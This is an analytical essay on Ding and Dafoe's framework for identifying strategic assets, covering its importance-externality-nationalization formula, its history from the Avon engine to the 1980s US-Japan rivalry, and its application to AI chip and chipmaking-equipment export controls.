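# Ding and Dafoe's logic of strategic assets as a framework for AI policy

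## How Ding and Dafoe define a strategic asset

In international relations, a strategic asset is a good or technology that deserves attention from the highest levels of the state. Oil, steel, radar and computer chips have all been called strategic at various times. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (*Security Studies*, 2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe offered a theory of when an asset is strategic. They had posted a preprint in January 2020. Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at the University of Oxford, and Ding worked there.

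Governments spend heavily on industries they call strategic but seldom define the word. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, reports that Washington has bought stakes in 40 companies in little more than a year, in chips, critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy, all industries it considers strategic. The largest early purchase was a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, worth $8.9 billion. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has picked 17 sectors as the basis of the country's growth strategy. Leo Lewis, in *Why 17 is not the magic number in industrial policy* (The Straits Times, 2026), thinks that is far too many for the purpose. Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki (2026), in *Critical Conditions*, complain that allied governments share no method for deciding which of their dependencies are the most dangerous, so nobody has an agreed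 basis for saying that one of them can wait.

The political scientist David Baldwin wrote in 1985 that people had been arguing over the meaning of "strategic good" for thirty years. A few years later, the economist David Teece observed that many had given up on a definition and simply "know a strategic industry when they see one." Ding and Dafoe looked to economics for a definition.

### Externalities and the formula

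An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on someone other than whoever decides to do it. Factory smoke is the usual example of a cost. As an example of a benefit, suppose a research project would cost a firm $10 million and earn it $8 million, while other firms in the same country would use the results to earn $15 million. The country would come out $13 million ahead, but the firm would lose $2 million, so it drops the project. Economists would say that the firm does not internalize the benefit to others, and that a government has a reason to step in.

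If firms in a rival country would profit just as much from the same results, the project is still worth having, and a government might still pay for it. But it doesn't give the country an edge over its rival. Ding and Dafoe call an externality rivalrous when it gives one nation an edge over another, and they call an asset strategic only if its externalities are both important and rivalrous. They also apply the idea of externalities to armed forces. A navy deciding what to develop puts its own needs first and doesn't count what the air force could have done with the same equipment.

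They put the theory into what they call a strategic formula:

**Strategic level of an asset = Importance × Externality × Nationalization**

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Freight transport scores higher than high-end fashion because it contributes more to growth. Externality is the extent to which uncoordinated firms and individual military organizations will give the asset less attention than the nation needs. Nationalization is the extent to which the externality favors one nation over its rivals, and does not refer to state ownership here. Basic medical research scores low on nationalization because a discovery made in one country soon helps patients in all of them.

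Because the three factors are multiplied rather than added, a zero on any one makes the whole product zero, however high the others are. Ding and Dafoe therefore describe the factors as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The results can look odd. Nuclear weapons, for example, may score low because the states that own them already weigh all their costs and benefits at the highest level, leaving nothing for a firm or a military branch to neglect. The formula identifies where leaders' attention would change something, rather than ranking assets by how much they matter to a country.

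An asset's score also depends on which state is assessing it and when. Ding and Dafoe take the perspective of a great power that wants to gain economic and military strength relative to its peers, with the rivalry between the United States and China in mind. A state that relied on cultural influence would have a different list of strategic assets, which might include a film industry like Hollywood.

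### What the older definitions missed

Earlier writers had mostly defined "strategic" in one of three ways. The most common definition was based on military significance. In 1958, the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling described the underlying assumption that goods are strategic only if a country can use them for war or turn them into something it can. Much of American export control, which legally limits the sale of listed goods and know-how abroad, still rests on this idea. Between 1989 and 1992, the US Department of Defense also published yearly lists of twenty technologies it thought critical to its weapons.

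Ding and Dafoe argue that an asset can be vital to an army without needing attention from the highest level of government. Their example is the M240 machine gun. Infantry platoons and armored vehicles cannot do without it, but most nations can easily build or buy such a gun, so no head of government needs to worry about the supply. Ding and Dafoe say the same of other small arms and various types of missile.

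Other writers call a good strategic if a country badly needs it and has no substitute for it. Norrin Ripsman and Jean-Marc Blanchard built a four-part test on this basis and applied it to British-German trade before the First World War, asking which goods each country could not do without and whether substitutes would have softened a cutoff. Ding and Dafoe keep most of this approach, but they object that it covers only the danger of losing supplies and that writers who use it rarely state the condition of rivalry. That condition matters because if a natural disaster cut off oil to two countries at war and hurt them equally, neither would gain an advantage over the other.

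In the 1980s, economists such as Paul Krugman developed strategic trade theory, which focuses on industries that reward the first entrants, are hard to enter later, or have benefits that spill over into the rest of the economy. The theory covers much of what the substitutability writers missed. But strategic trade theorists mostly left out the military, and they tended to treat a lasting lead and a widely shared benefit as one phenomenon. Ding and Dafoe separate the two because they call for different policies.

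### Three ways an asset becomes strategic

Most of the theory's content is in the externality factor. Ding and Dafoe describe three forms of externality, which they call logics. For each one, we can usefully ask who neglects the asset and why.

The **cumulative logic** applies where early or large producers gain advantages that keep others out. Costs fall as output grows, engineers learn from each failed prototype, and customers stay with the standard that everyone else uses. A newcomer must spend heavily for years and may never earn the money back. Private investors therefore put in less than the nation would like, and armed forces need explicit state help to make up the difference. Aircraft engines since 1945 are the main example. China's defense firms still trail the leading producers despite government support, because research is expensive and the learning curve is steep. Stealth fighters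 are an extreme case. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli have argued that the skill of making them lies in the collective memory of the organizations that build them, so a rival that stole the blueprints, or even kidnapped the engineers, might still be unable to build the plane.

High barriers to entry are not in themselves an externality, because the firm that overcomes them earns the extra profits and so has a strong reason to try. But its shareholders have no reason to count the nation's wider stake in whether the industry ends up at home or with a rival country. This gap between private and national interest is real, but it is less clear-cut than the textbook case of research that other firms copy, and an industry seeking subsidies can easily exaggerate it.

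Ding and Dafoe also use "cumulative" more narrowly than some other writers on war. Stephen Van Evera, a scholar of the causes of war, used it for any resource that helps its owner win or protect other resources. By that definition, uranium ore became more cumulative once atomic bombs existed. Ding and Dafoe would say that uranium became more important rather than more cumulative, because one country's investment in ore did not stop other countries from getting their own, unless it tried to corner the world market.

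The **infrastructure logic** applies where an asset benefits much of the national economy or military in ways its makers cannot charge for. American railroads between 1850 and 1890 are the economic example. Railroad companies could charge for tickets and freight, but not for giving manufacturers a market big enough for mass production or letting employers hire from farther away. A company that collects only part of the value it creates will build too little track.

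The same failure occurred inside the German military with radar. German engineers had an early lead over the British, and the German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s, but the navy shared nothing with the air force. Nobody set up a proper link between the radar units, the fighter units and the commanders. Ding and Dafoe say that when British bombers attacked in the first days of the Second World War, German radar detected them but no fighters went out to meet them. The British had less advanced sets, but they had a system for passing on the number, course and heading of incoming aircraft in a standard form, so that a sighting on the coast led to an order to a squadron. Radar was most useful to a country whose forces all shared it, but no single service had much reason to share it on its own initiative.

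Infrastructure assets are often dual-use, meaning useful to both civilians and soldiers. The US military paid for ARPAnet, a computer network meant to keep information flowing after a nuclear attack, and that investment helped to produce the internet. The planners did not foresee this, which suggests that such benefits are hard to spot in advance. The benefits can also be smaller than they look. Ding and Dafoe cite evidence from 1980s research that chip firms captured most of the gains from their own research, despite the industry's reputation for enormous spillovers to the rest of electronics. Where that is true, firms have enough reason to invest on their own, and the case for state support is weaker.

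The **dependency logic** applies where an asset is essential, has few substitutes and could be cut off. The problem is too much exposure, whereas in the other two logics it is too little investment. If a manufacturer buys a material from the cheapest foreign supplier and the supply stops, the manufacturer loses some sales, but the country may lose a war. The price does not reflect that larger loss, so each firm keeps buying from the same supplier, and together they leave the country vulnerable to anyone who can interrupt the trade.

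Nitrates in the First World War are the standard example of a strategic asset. Germany needed them for explosives, but the world's main supplier was Chile, across an ocean that the Royal Navy controlled, and the British blockade stopped the shipments. German chemists eventually made up much of the shortfall by producing ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Chilean nitrates lost their strategic importance once this substitute was available at scale.

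Many of these ideas go back to the economist Albert Hirschman, who published a book on trade and national power in 1945. As the IMF (2026) recounts in its magazine *Finance & Development*, Hirschman argued that two countries can both gain from trade without gaining equally, and that this inequality is a source of power.

### Assets that fail, and assets that do too well

Ding and Dafoe sort nine assets by scoring them one or zero on each factor, to show how the factors and the logics fit together. All nine count as important.

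| Logic | Important, but no externality | Important, with an externality that favors no nation | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Steel (since the 1990s) | ITER (since 1985) | Aircraft engines (since 1945) |
| Infrastructure | Real estate | Publications in basic science | Recombinant DNA technology (since 1980) |
| Dependency | Wheat | Ozone | Integrated circuits (since 1980) |

Every economy needs steel, but Ding and Dafoe judge that its producers no longer have the kind of lead that shuts others out. Wheat is even more essential, but many countries grow it. (The scores are for a great power. A poor country that imports most of its bread might dispute wheat's score of zero.) ITER, a 35-nation project to show that fusion power can work on a large scale, fails to qualify for a different reason. It has an externality, because any competitor would face enormous barriers, but whatever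 the partners learn will spread among all of them. Papers in basic science are similar. Their authors cannot charge for most of the good they do, and scientists in a rival country can read them the same day.

The table has no asset that fails on importance, but Ding and Dafoe describe one in the text, a new brewing technique that improves so much with practice that latecomers cannot catch up. The technique would be good for the brewer's business but would not change the balance of power.

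Oil is at the other end, and *The Logic of Strategic Assets* applies all three logics to it. Drilling, refining and shipping oil on a large scale took capital and experience that newcomers lacked. Cheap liquid fuel made trucks, ships, aircraft and factories more productive, and this benefit went well beyond what oil companies could charge for. The large deposits lay in a few places, often at the end of a long sea route.

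When several logics apply to an asset, they can favor different choices. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, had to decide whether its new warships should burn coal or oil. Oil made ships faster, let them refuel at sea and freed the men who would have shoveled coal. The infrastructure logic favored oil because the whole fleet would benefit. But Britain had almost no oil and some of the best steam coal in the world, in Wales, so the dependency logic favored coal. Churchill chose oil, and in 1914 the government bought a controlling share of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company to make the supply safer.

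Churchill could not have made that choice from the formula alone. A single score for oil would have been very high, but it would only have confirmed that oil needed attention, which he already knew. Seeing the two externalities separately helped because he could then take the benefit of one and spend money on reducing the other. Export controls raise a similar conflict. A ban on selling a technology may keep a rival dependent, but Ding and Dafoe note that such restrictions often also slow innovation at home.

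### The problem of scale

Multiplying importance, externality and nationalization in a formula can tempt people to put in numbers. In an invented example with scores between zero and one, asset A gets 0.9 for importance because it is vital, 0.9 for externality because firms badly neglect it, and 0.1 for nationalization because nearly all its benefits spread to rivals. Asset B gets 0.6 for all three.

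A: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081

B: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

B ranks well above A, although A's scores have the larger sum, 1.9 against 1.8, because the factors are multiplied so that one low score pulls down the whole product. If a second analyst judges that more of asset A's benefit stays at home and gives it a nationalization score of 0.3, A's product rises to 0.243 and A moves ahead of B. The ranking reverses at a score of about 0.27, and it is hard to think of evidence that would settle whether the right score is 0.25 or 0.3. The factors have no agreed scale, so two analysts who accept the theory and agree on every fact can still rank the same assets in opposite orders.

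If one analyst scores importance out of 1 and another out of 100, multiplying the factors still ranks the assets in the same order. But the ranking can change if analysts disagree about where zero lies. Adding 0.4 to the nationalization score of both assets in the first example, as if the analyst had started counting from a lower point, gives A 0.405 and B 0.36. This reverses their order, even though the gap between their nationalization scores is unchanged. Zero externality would mean that the firm already takes everything into account, and zero nationalization would mean that rivals gain just as much. Zero is harder to define for importance, which has to put economic growth and success in war on a single scale, because nobody has a way to convert one into the other.

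Economists can measure some parts of this definition. Hirschman's work led to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which regulators now use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. The IMF notes that its original purpose was to measure the economic power of nations. The index is usually the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares. If one country supplies 80 percent of a material and two others supply 10 percent each, the index is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.66. With five equal suppliers, it is 0.20. This measures one part of dependency, but it doesn't account for whether the material has a substitute or whether the big supplier is an ally. On nationalization, Ding and Dafoe cite a study of how quickly the benefits of research fade with distance. It found that this effect had weakened by 20 percent, though local benefits still mattered. Both measures are useful, but there is no obvious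 way to multiply one by the other.

Ding and Dafoe write that the formula only "roughly" captures their framework. They describe the ones and zeros in their table as a simplification of continuous factors, and they admit that the cutoffs are unclear in some cases. Political scientists face the same problem when they ask whether Malawi qualifies as a democracy. Ding and Dafoe say the theory has a "diagnostic function", a phrase they take from Alexander George and Richard Smoke's work on deterrence theory. It is meant to help a policymaker understand a situation, and they say it cannot resolve debates about which assets are strategic.

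This is a fair defense of the theory. Telling a machine gun from an aircraft engine doesn't require precise scores, and two officials who disagree about an asset can at least find out whether they disagree about its importance, its neglect by firms or its value to a rival. The defense is less reassuring for a finance ministry with 17 sectors on its list and money for five. Few of those sectors will clearly score zero on any factor, so the ministry has to rank the ones in the gray zone, where the formula is least reliable.

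## The historical cases: a British jet engine and the US–Japan technology rivalry

### The Avon 2 engine

In the early 1950s, the United States tried to stop Britain from selling the second version of the de Havilland Comet, the world's first commercial jet, abroad because of its Rolls-Royce Avon 2 engines. Ding and Dafoe used the dispute as an example in the preprint of *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, but it isn't in the published article.

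Thomas Schelling argued that clothing could be as strategic as planes. A country that imports its clothing can move workers from textile mills to aircraft factories, so a ban on selling it planes may achieve little if it can still buy shirts. His argument holds as long as a country can turn one resource into another. Ding and Dafoe thought the Avon 2 was different. Former textile workers could help build more planes of a known design, but they could not supply the design of an engine the country didn't have.

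The Avon was an axial-flow engine, which sends air straight through and is more efficient than the older centrifugal kind. Engel (2000) writes in *We are not concerned who the buyer is* that Soviet bombers lacked this type of engine and so could not reach targets in the continental United States. American officials feared that Soviet agents would get an Avon from a foreign airline and copy it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the Soviet Union had already copied an earlier Rolls-Royce engine, the Nene, which Britain had agreed to sell it. Within 18 months of the first delivery, Soviet technicians were putting exact copies into the MiG-15, a fighter that outpaced the first American jets in Korea.

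Britain expected no American jetliner to carry passengers before 1957, and it badly needed foreign currency. The supply minister told Churchill that the Comet could establish an industry "of the utmost strategic and economic importance." As safeguards, the cabinet offered to have British technicians do all scheduled maintenance for an engine's first 18 months of service and to bar Comets from flying over communist territory. Washington wanted a veto, citing a 1949 agreement on shared engine research. One American negotiator privately admitted that the US aircraft industry was also pressing for limits on the sales. Both governments had a reason to call the engine strategic, but exporting it would extend the commercial lead that mattered to Britain and increase the military danger that worried the United States.

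The argument lasted nearly two years, and neither side won. Three Comets exploded in flight, and Britain grounded the fleet in 1954. On May Day that year, new Soviet bombers flew over Red Square. Their axial-flow engines, which Soviet engineers had built without British help, appeared to be more powerful than the Avon.

The Nene in 1946 and the Avon a few years later were both advanced engines that the Soviet Union lacked. The sale of the Nene mattered a great deal, but a ban on selling the Avon would have gained the West very little. The difference was how soon Soviet engineers could build a comparable engine on their own, which nobody in London or Washington knew. The American general Hoyt Vandenberg gave a clue in 1951, when he told a secret Senate hearing that the Soviet copies of the Nene were much better than the originals. Calling a technology strategic because a rival has no substitute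 therefore requires a forecast of how soon the rival's engineers could develop one.

### America's lists of critical technologies

Ding and Dafoe's main historical case is the American response to Japan in the 1980s and 1990s. As Japanese firms took the lead in several fields, American government agencies, academics and trade associations published dozens of lists of critical technologies. Ding and Dafoe chose this period because it left a large record, it resembles the present rivalry with China, and enough time has passed to judge the choices. They look for false positives, meaning technologies that officials called strategic but the framework would exclude, and false negatives, meaning technologies that officials missed but the framework would include. They expect false positives to be easier to find because interest groups use the word "strategic" so freely.

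Trade statistics provide one of the false positives. In 1986, the Department of Commerce reported a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-tech industries, and a string of councils, commissions and institutes followed. But the department had counted whole industries, so its category for office and computing machines included scales and cash registers. Counting by product instead turned a $17 billion deficit for 1985 to 1988 into a $3.5 billion surplus. Neither method shows which products were strategic, because neither measures externalities. The makers of an advanced product may already have all the reason they need to invest in it.

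Biotechnology is a set of techniques that many industries can use, but the lists treated it as one industry, mostly a medical one. Four influential reports named it as critical without addressing whether it already had enough federal money. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment did examine that question, and suggested that Congress consider cutting funds for basic biomedical research, where private efforts were doing well, and spending the money on uses in farming, chemicals and waste management.

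Officials did better with supercomputers and steel, where they applied what Ding and Dafoe would decades later call the cumulative logic. They protected supercomputers more actively, even though the market for steel was far larger. Firms that had built one generation of supercomputers were better at building the next, and an early lead in sales brought a library of software that newcomers lacked. By 1993, American firms had 85 percent of the public-sector supercomputer market in Europe. Steelmaking had become standardized and spread easily between countries, which was partly why Washington was readier to make concessions in steel disputes.

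Other writers agree that the lists were poor. Mary Ellen Mogee reviewed six of them in 1991 and found that they used different criteria and little or no theory. A federal panel, set up in 1990 to say what a critical technology was, gave no criteria and left the choice to its 13 members. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment has since written that such lists often did little more than reflect stakeholder interests. Its support is only partly independent, because it relies on some of the same reviews as Ding and Dafoe. The government itself seems to have lost faith in the exercise. Popper (1998) explains in *Critical Technologies* that the administration chose not to update its third national list and asked private industry for its views instead. The practice has returned, though. In *How Nations Prioritize Critical Technologies*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a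 think tank, counted 112 lists published or updated since 2022.

### The dispute over machine tools

Machine tools cut and shape metal, and most manufacturers depend on machines made with them. In 1986, President Reagan asked several countries to limit their exports of machine tools to the United States. Ding and Dafoe say the government had designated the entire industry as strategic, which they consider far too broad. Many standard models came from a wide range of countries, so no single country could cut off the supply. New suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were also reducing America's dependence on Japan, and Ding and Dafoe say the agreement to limit exports held these suppliers back. Ding and Dafoe would have concentrated on the few types for which Japan dominated American imports, such as grinders for ceramics.

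Dinopoulos and Kreinin, the economists Ding and Dafoe cite on the causes of the agreement, describe a narrower policy in *The U.S. VER on Machine Tools* (1991; a VER is a voluntary export restraint). They report that the industry's trade association asked for limits on 18 types of machine, but the Commerce Department found a threat to national security in only seven, which made up about half of imports. The formal agreement covered only Japan and Taiwan. West Germany and Switzerland refused to sign but were informally expected not to replace the restricted imports with their own.

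So officials had already looked at particular kinds of machines rather than the industry as a whole, though by Ding and Dafoe's standard they did not always choose the right ones. Their seven categories left out grinders but included simple lathes without computer control, for which the agreement set Japan's share of American consumption at just under 5 percent. The categories also included computer-controlled lathes and machining centers, for which the United States did depend on Japan. The agreement let Japan keep 57 percent of American consumption for the lathes and 52 percent for the machining centers.

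The import figures give little support to the claim about new suppliers. American imports of the restricted types from Britain rose from 1,689 machines in 1987 to 2,660 in 1988. The world total minus the six countries that Dinopoulos and Kreinin list separately was 5,944 machines in 1986, 4,503 in 1987 and 6,002 in 1988. That remainder includes Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain. They might have sold more without the agreement, but we can't tell from two years of data.

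Ding and Dafoe also say that the agreement had little to do with lobbying. This claim has some support, since the industry had nearly 1,300 firms, two-thirds of them with fewer than 20 employees, and so many small firms find it hard to organize. But the industry's trade association filed the petition in 1983, after a recession in which the industry lost 35 percent of its jobs. Dinopoulos and Kreinin conclude that the industry's decline and its perceived military value together explain why it won protection.

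Thomas Bayard of the Institute for International Economics, who commented on Dinopoulos and Kreinin's paper, thought the security concern was valid. Military planners had assumed two wars at once and found that American toolmakers could not increase production fast enough. The joint chiefs of staff could not guarantee imports during a war, and this decided the matter. If wartime shipping was the danger, a new supplier in Spain was not much help, because its machines would have to cross an ocean too. The number of supplier countries is a good measure of the risk from a Japanese embargo, but a much weaker measure of the risk from a war that stops shipping.

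Bayard still thought the agreement looked like a very costly remedy, because every factory that bought machine tools had to pay for it. Dinopoulos and Kreinin estimate that it accounted for 17 percent of the price of an American machine tool in 1987 and had no significant effect in 1988, though another commentator, Kala Krishna, doubted their method. Bayard suggested that the government could have stockpiled tools or subsidized investment in them. If the real shortage was of skilled machinists, a wage subsidy would have been better. Officials could not have chosen among these remedies just by correctly judging that machine tools were strategic.

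Japan's economic troubles later weakened its machine tool makers, which Ding and Dafoe say removed the long-term danger to the United States. It may have removed the danger of depending on Japan, but the American machine tool industry is still weak. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, finds in *Mapping Industrial Strength* (2025) that the United States lags in both making and using machine tools, especially compared with other high-wage economies.

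### Rayon and military software

The false negatives are more persuasive. In November 1988, Avtex Fibers, a rayon manufacturer in Virginia, announced that it was closing and blamed foreign competition in the clothing business. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Holding the Edge*, a 1989 report to Congress, the Department of Defense and NASA then discovered that no other company made a fiber they needed to protect missile and rocket nozzles from the heat of burning fuel. The Los Angeles Times' *Avtex Defense Supply Firm Stops Operations* reported that an acrylic yarn might work as well or better, but switching would require at least two years of testing. The makers of one Navy missile had enough rayon to last until February.

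The Avtex case fits the dependency logic well. The Los Angeles Times' *Avtex, Maker of Fiber for Shuttle, to Reopen Plant* reported that fiber for the space shuttle's boosters made up only about 5 percent of Avtex's production, so the company's survival depended on a clothing market unrelated to missiles. The US government produced 16 studies of the globalization of defense production in this period, but Avtex was an American company with an American plant. Ding and Dafoe rightly point out that a sole domestic supplier can also be a danger.

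The case less clearly needed attention from the highest levels of the state, as a strategic asset should. NASA and the Department of Defense encouraged aerospace companies to sign long-term contracts with Avtex, and the plant reopened within weeks. EPA's *Avtex Fibers Superfund Site Fourth Five-Year Review Report* (2013) records that Virginia revoked the plant's discharge permit about a year later and that Avtex then shut down.

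Nobody could have used a formula to score how strategic the rayon was before learning that the missiles depended on it. In 1988, a government advisory board concluded that neither the Pentagon nor industry had a way to measure such dependence. *The Lifeline Is Still in Danger*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a search for the source of special glass in the Apache helicopter's sights. The search led through seven or eight tiers of subcontractors to a Pennsylvania firm that records did not list as a defense contractor. The firm was the only supplier for every system that used precision glass. Better information would have helped in both cases, with or without a better definition of "strategic."

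Software is a stranger example of a false negative, because the Pentagon's list of critical technologies for 1990 included software production. Ding and Dafoe argue that the Pentagon saw the importance of software but neglected the benefits of sharing it. By the mid-1980s, weapons programs were using about 400 programming languages and variants, and software problems were delaying some programs and ending others. The Pentagon tried to standardize on one new language, Ada, but the office in charge never had a budget above $7 million, and the armed services fought the plan. When the Secretary of Defense's office called contractors to a conference on common standards, the Air Force sent nobody, which in effect exempted its new fighter, one of the most complex software projects of the time.

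Because Ada was designed for the Pentagon, it also made it harder for the military to borrow from commercial software, which was advancing much faster than its own. One Pentagon executive admitted that the department would have done better to pick almost any existing language. But the Office of Technology Assessment attributed most of the gap between military and commercial software to the Pentagon's own regulations and standards. Software companies also avoided defense work because they feared losing the rights to their data. Even officials who fully understood the infrastructure logic would have had to rewrite the procurement rules and overrule the Air Force.

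### How the size of the category changes the verdict

Several of these mistakes came from applying one label to a whole sector. Products within a sector can have very different suppliers, so a sector-wide average can hide dependence on a single supplier. Suppose a sector has ten kinds of machine with equal sales. Five countries share the market for nine of them equally, but one of those countries makes all of the tenth. That country has 28 percent of the whole sector and the other four have 18 percent each, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of 0.208, barely above the 0.20 for five equal suppliers. For the tenth machine alone, the index is 1. An official who looks only at the sector sees healthy competition, even if a factory that loses its supply of the tenth machine cannot use the other nine instead. Dinopoulos and Kreinin note that buyers of real machine tools can hardly ever substitute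 a vertical computer-controlled lathe for a horizontal one.

A category can also be too narrow. A common programming language benefits every military service, so an analyst who studied one fighter's software would have missed most of the benefit. Biotechnology looked different once the Office of Technology Assessment considered farms and chemical plants as well as medicine. Analysts usually have to look at single products to find a dangerous dependency, but they have to follow a technology everywhere it is used to find a shared benefit.

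Ding and Dafoe leave to future research the question of whether "strategic" should apply to single innovations, classes of techniques, technological systems or entire sectors. Their own examples include steel, wheat and integrated circuits, which are about as broad as the categories they criticize. A critic could challenge these examples the same way they challenged machine tools, perhaps by finding one grade of steel that only one country makes.

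### How far the evidence goes

Ding and Dafoe chose the cases themselves, and they judged them knowing how the rivalry with Japan had ended. Their method is also somewhat circular. They count a label as false when it disagrees with their framework, so a collection of false labels cannot prove that the framework was right and the officials wrong. Avtex is the best example partly because the missile makers were running out of fiber regardless of whether the framework is right.

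Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that no counterfactual shows that identifying strategic assets better would have made the United States richer or safer. Their theory implies that a state that does this better will tend to gain wealth and power, all else being equal. In practice, other things are never equal, because identifying an asset is only one step in technology policy, which is only one influence on a country's fortunes. They say that the cases are meant to illustrate the framework's usefulness, not to prove the causal claim.

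That is a reasonable position, but *The Logic of Strategic Assets* does not keep to it throughout. Before presenting the evidence, Ding and Dafoe call the rivalry with Japan "a crucial test" of the framework's analytical value, and they write that mistaken labels "hampered U.S. economic and military competitiveness" in this period. The second statement is a causal claim, but they do not estimate the damage. In machine tools, the example with the most data, the measured harm was a price increase that lasted about a year.

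## AI chips, chipmaking equipment and general-purpose models judged by the framework

Ding and Dafoe judged the rivalry with Japan in hindsight, but their verdicts on AI were forecasts, which later events can support or undermine. In the January 2020 preprint, they named AI hardware as the most likely case of the dependency logic, but in the published version of *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, they put the infrastructure logic first because they expected AI to matter most by making the whole economy and the armed forces more productive. They also thought dependency was getting a disproportionate share of attention.

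Dependence on foreign suppliers has had far more attention since the paper was published, as most of the conflict between the United States and China over AI has been about who can cut off whose supplies. Like "machine tools" in 1986, "AI" covers too many different things to assess as a single asset. Chips, chipmaking equipment and the models that run on the chips have different suppliers and spread at very different speeds.

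### Chipmaking machines and the allies who sell them

Ding and Dafoe find all three logics in computer chips, although their table lists chips under dependency. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and its engineers learn from each generation. Chips also make nearly every other industry more productive. Very few companies can produce the best chips, and those companies depend on a small group of equipment makers.

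This gave Washington an obvious way to hold China back, but Ding and Dafoe saw a drawback. American firms had only about half of the equipment market, so a ban could deny China some machines while handing sales to European and Japanese competitors. Suppose Chinese factories buy $10 billion of machines a year, half of them American. If Washington bans its own firms from selling, and foreign firms can replace four-fifths of the missing machines, China goes without $1 billion of equipment. American firms lose $5 billion in sales and their competitors gain $4 billion. The dependency logic favors the ban, but the cumulative logic counts against it because the competitors will spend some of their added revenue on developing the next generation of machines.

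The figure of one half is an average over many kinds of machine. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. American firms are strongest in machines that deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material. A ban on a machine that only American firms make diverts few sales to foreign competitors, at least until one of them learns to build it.

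In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Because it acted alone at first, it immediately faced the trade-off. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to their own restrictions in early 2023, but ASML could still sell China many of its older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.

A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would go further. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*, it covers immersion DUV machines, the more capable of the older type, and gives allies 150 days to align their controls. It also covers support for machines that China already has. Those machines would keep running under a ban on new sales, but without servicing some would gradually stop working. Up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between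 US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) describes the further argument that Washington risks undermining the technological advantage it wants to protect. The Dutch have an obvious interest in making this argument, but it follows the cumulative logic and is close to the one Ding and Dafoe made about American firms.

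The formula is hard to apply to allies because an analyst has to decide who the rivals are before scoring nationalization. If a California firm loses a sale to a firm in Tokyo, the United States loses ground to Japan but not to China. In 1986, the US government would have counted that as a strategic loss. Today it needs Japan's cooperation for the controls to work, and might reasonably consider the lost sale a small sacrifice for that cooperation.

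### Selling AI chips to China

American policy on the chips themselves has changed direction several times. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips across much of the world. The Trump administration declined to enforce it. In April 2025, it stopped Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, from selling China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It let those sales resume that summer and later allowed sales of the more powerful H200, with a 25 percent tariff.

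China could exploit a dependency too. In October 2025, it announced new export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China agreed to suspend the controls the next month, and in exchange the United States suspended for one year a rule that extended its trade blacklists to affiliates of listed companies. Each country won a concession by threatening to withhold something the other could not quickly replace.

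Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips in the third quarter but has since stopped shipping them, even with US permission. The Hopper generation includes the H200.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centers abroad instead of importing chips. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a rule of November 16 meant to stop this. Overseas data centers that supply a significant volume of computing power to firms with headquarters in China must get an American license within 90 days or risk losing future chip shipments. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a license too, except for American companies with data centers there. Systems that serve online shops and social media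 are exempt. The earlier controls treated the chip as the strategic asset, but AI developers need its computing power, wherever the chip is.

Congress may soon reduce the president's freedom to change course. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that leaders of both chambers have agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, and he gave his support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

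### Do the chip controls work?

*Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defends chip export controls as a "strategic speed bump" meant to slow China rather than stop it. Its best evidence is an admission by the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, that chip controls were the company's biggest constraint. The argument starts from the dependency logic but also relies on the cumulative logic, because CNAS expects an early lead in hardware to bring compounding benefits as AI needs more computing power.

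CNAS was answering a critic who wanted to sell more chips to China so that Chinese developers would come to rely on American software. That argument is also cumulative, since it depends on customers staying with the standard they already use. CNAS replied that Beijing has had a policy of replacing American suppliers for decades and will not let its companies become locked in. CNAS seems right about this, because governments can override customers' habits, and the Chinese government began backing replacements for Nvidia well before the American controls.

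Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail. Smuggling through third countries is reportedly widespread. Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and DeepSeek released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals. The benefits of AI also depend increasingly on how quickly a country puts it to use. The points about smuggling and algorithms count against the dependency logic, which requires that somebody can cut off the supply and that the asset has few substitutes. The point about use relies on the infrastructure logic.

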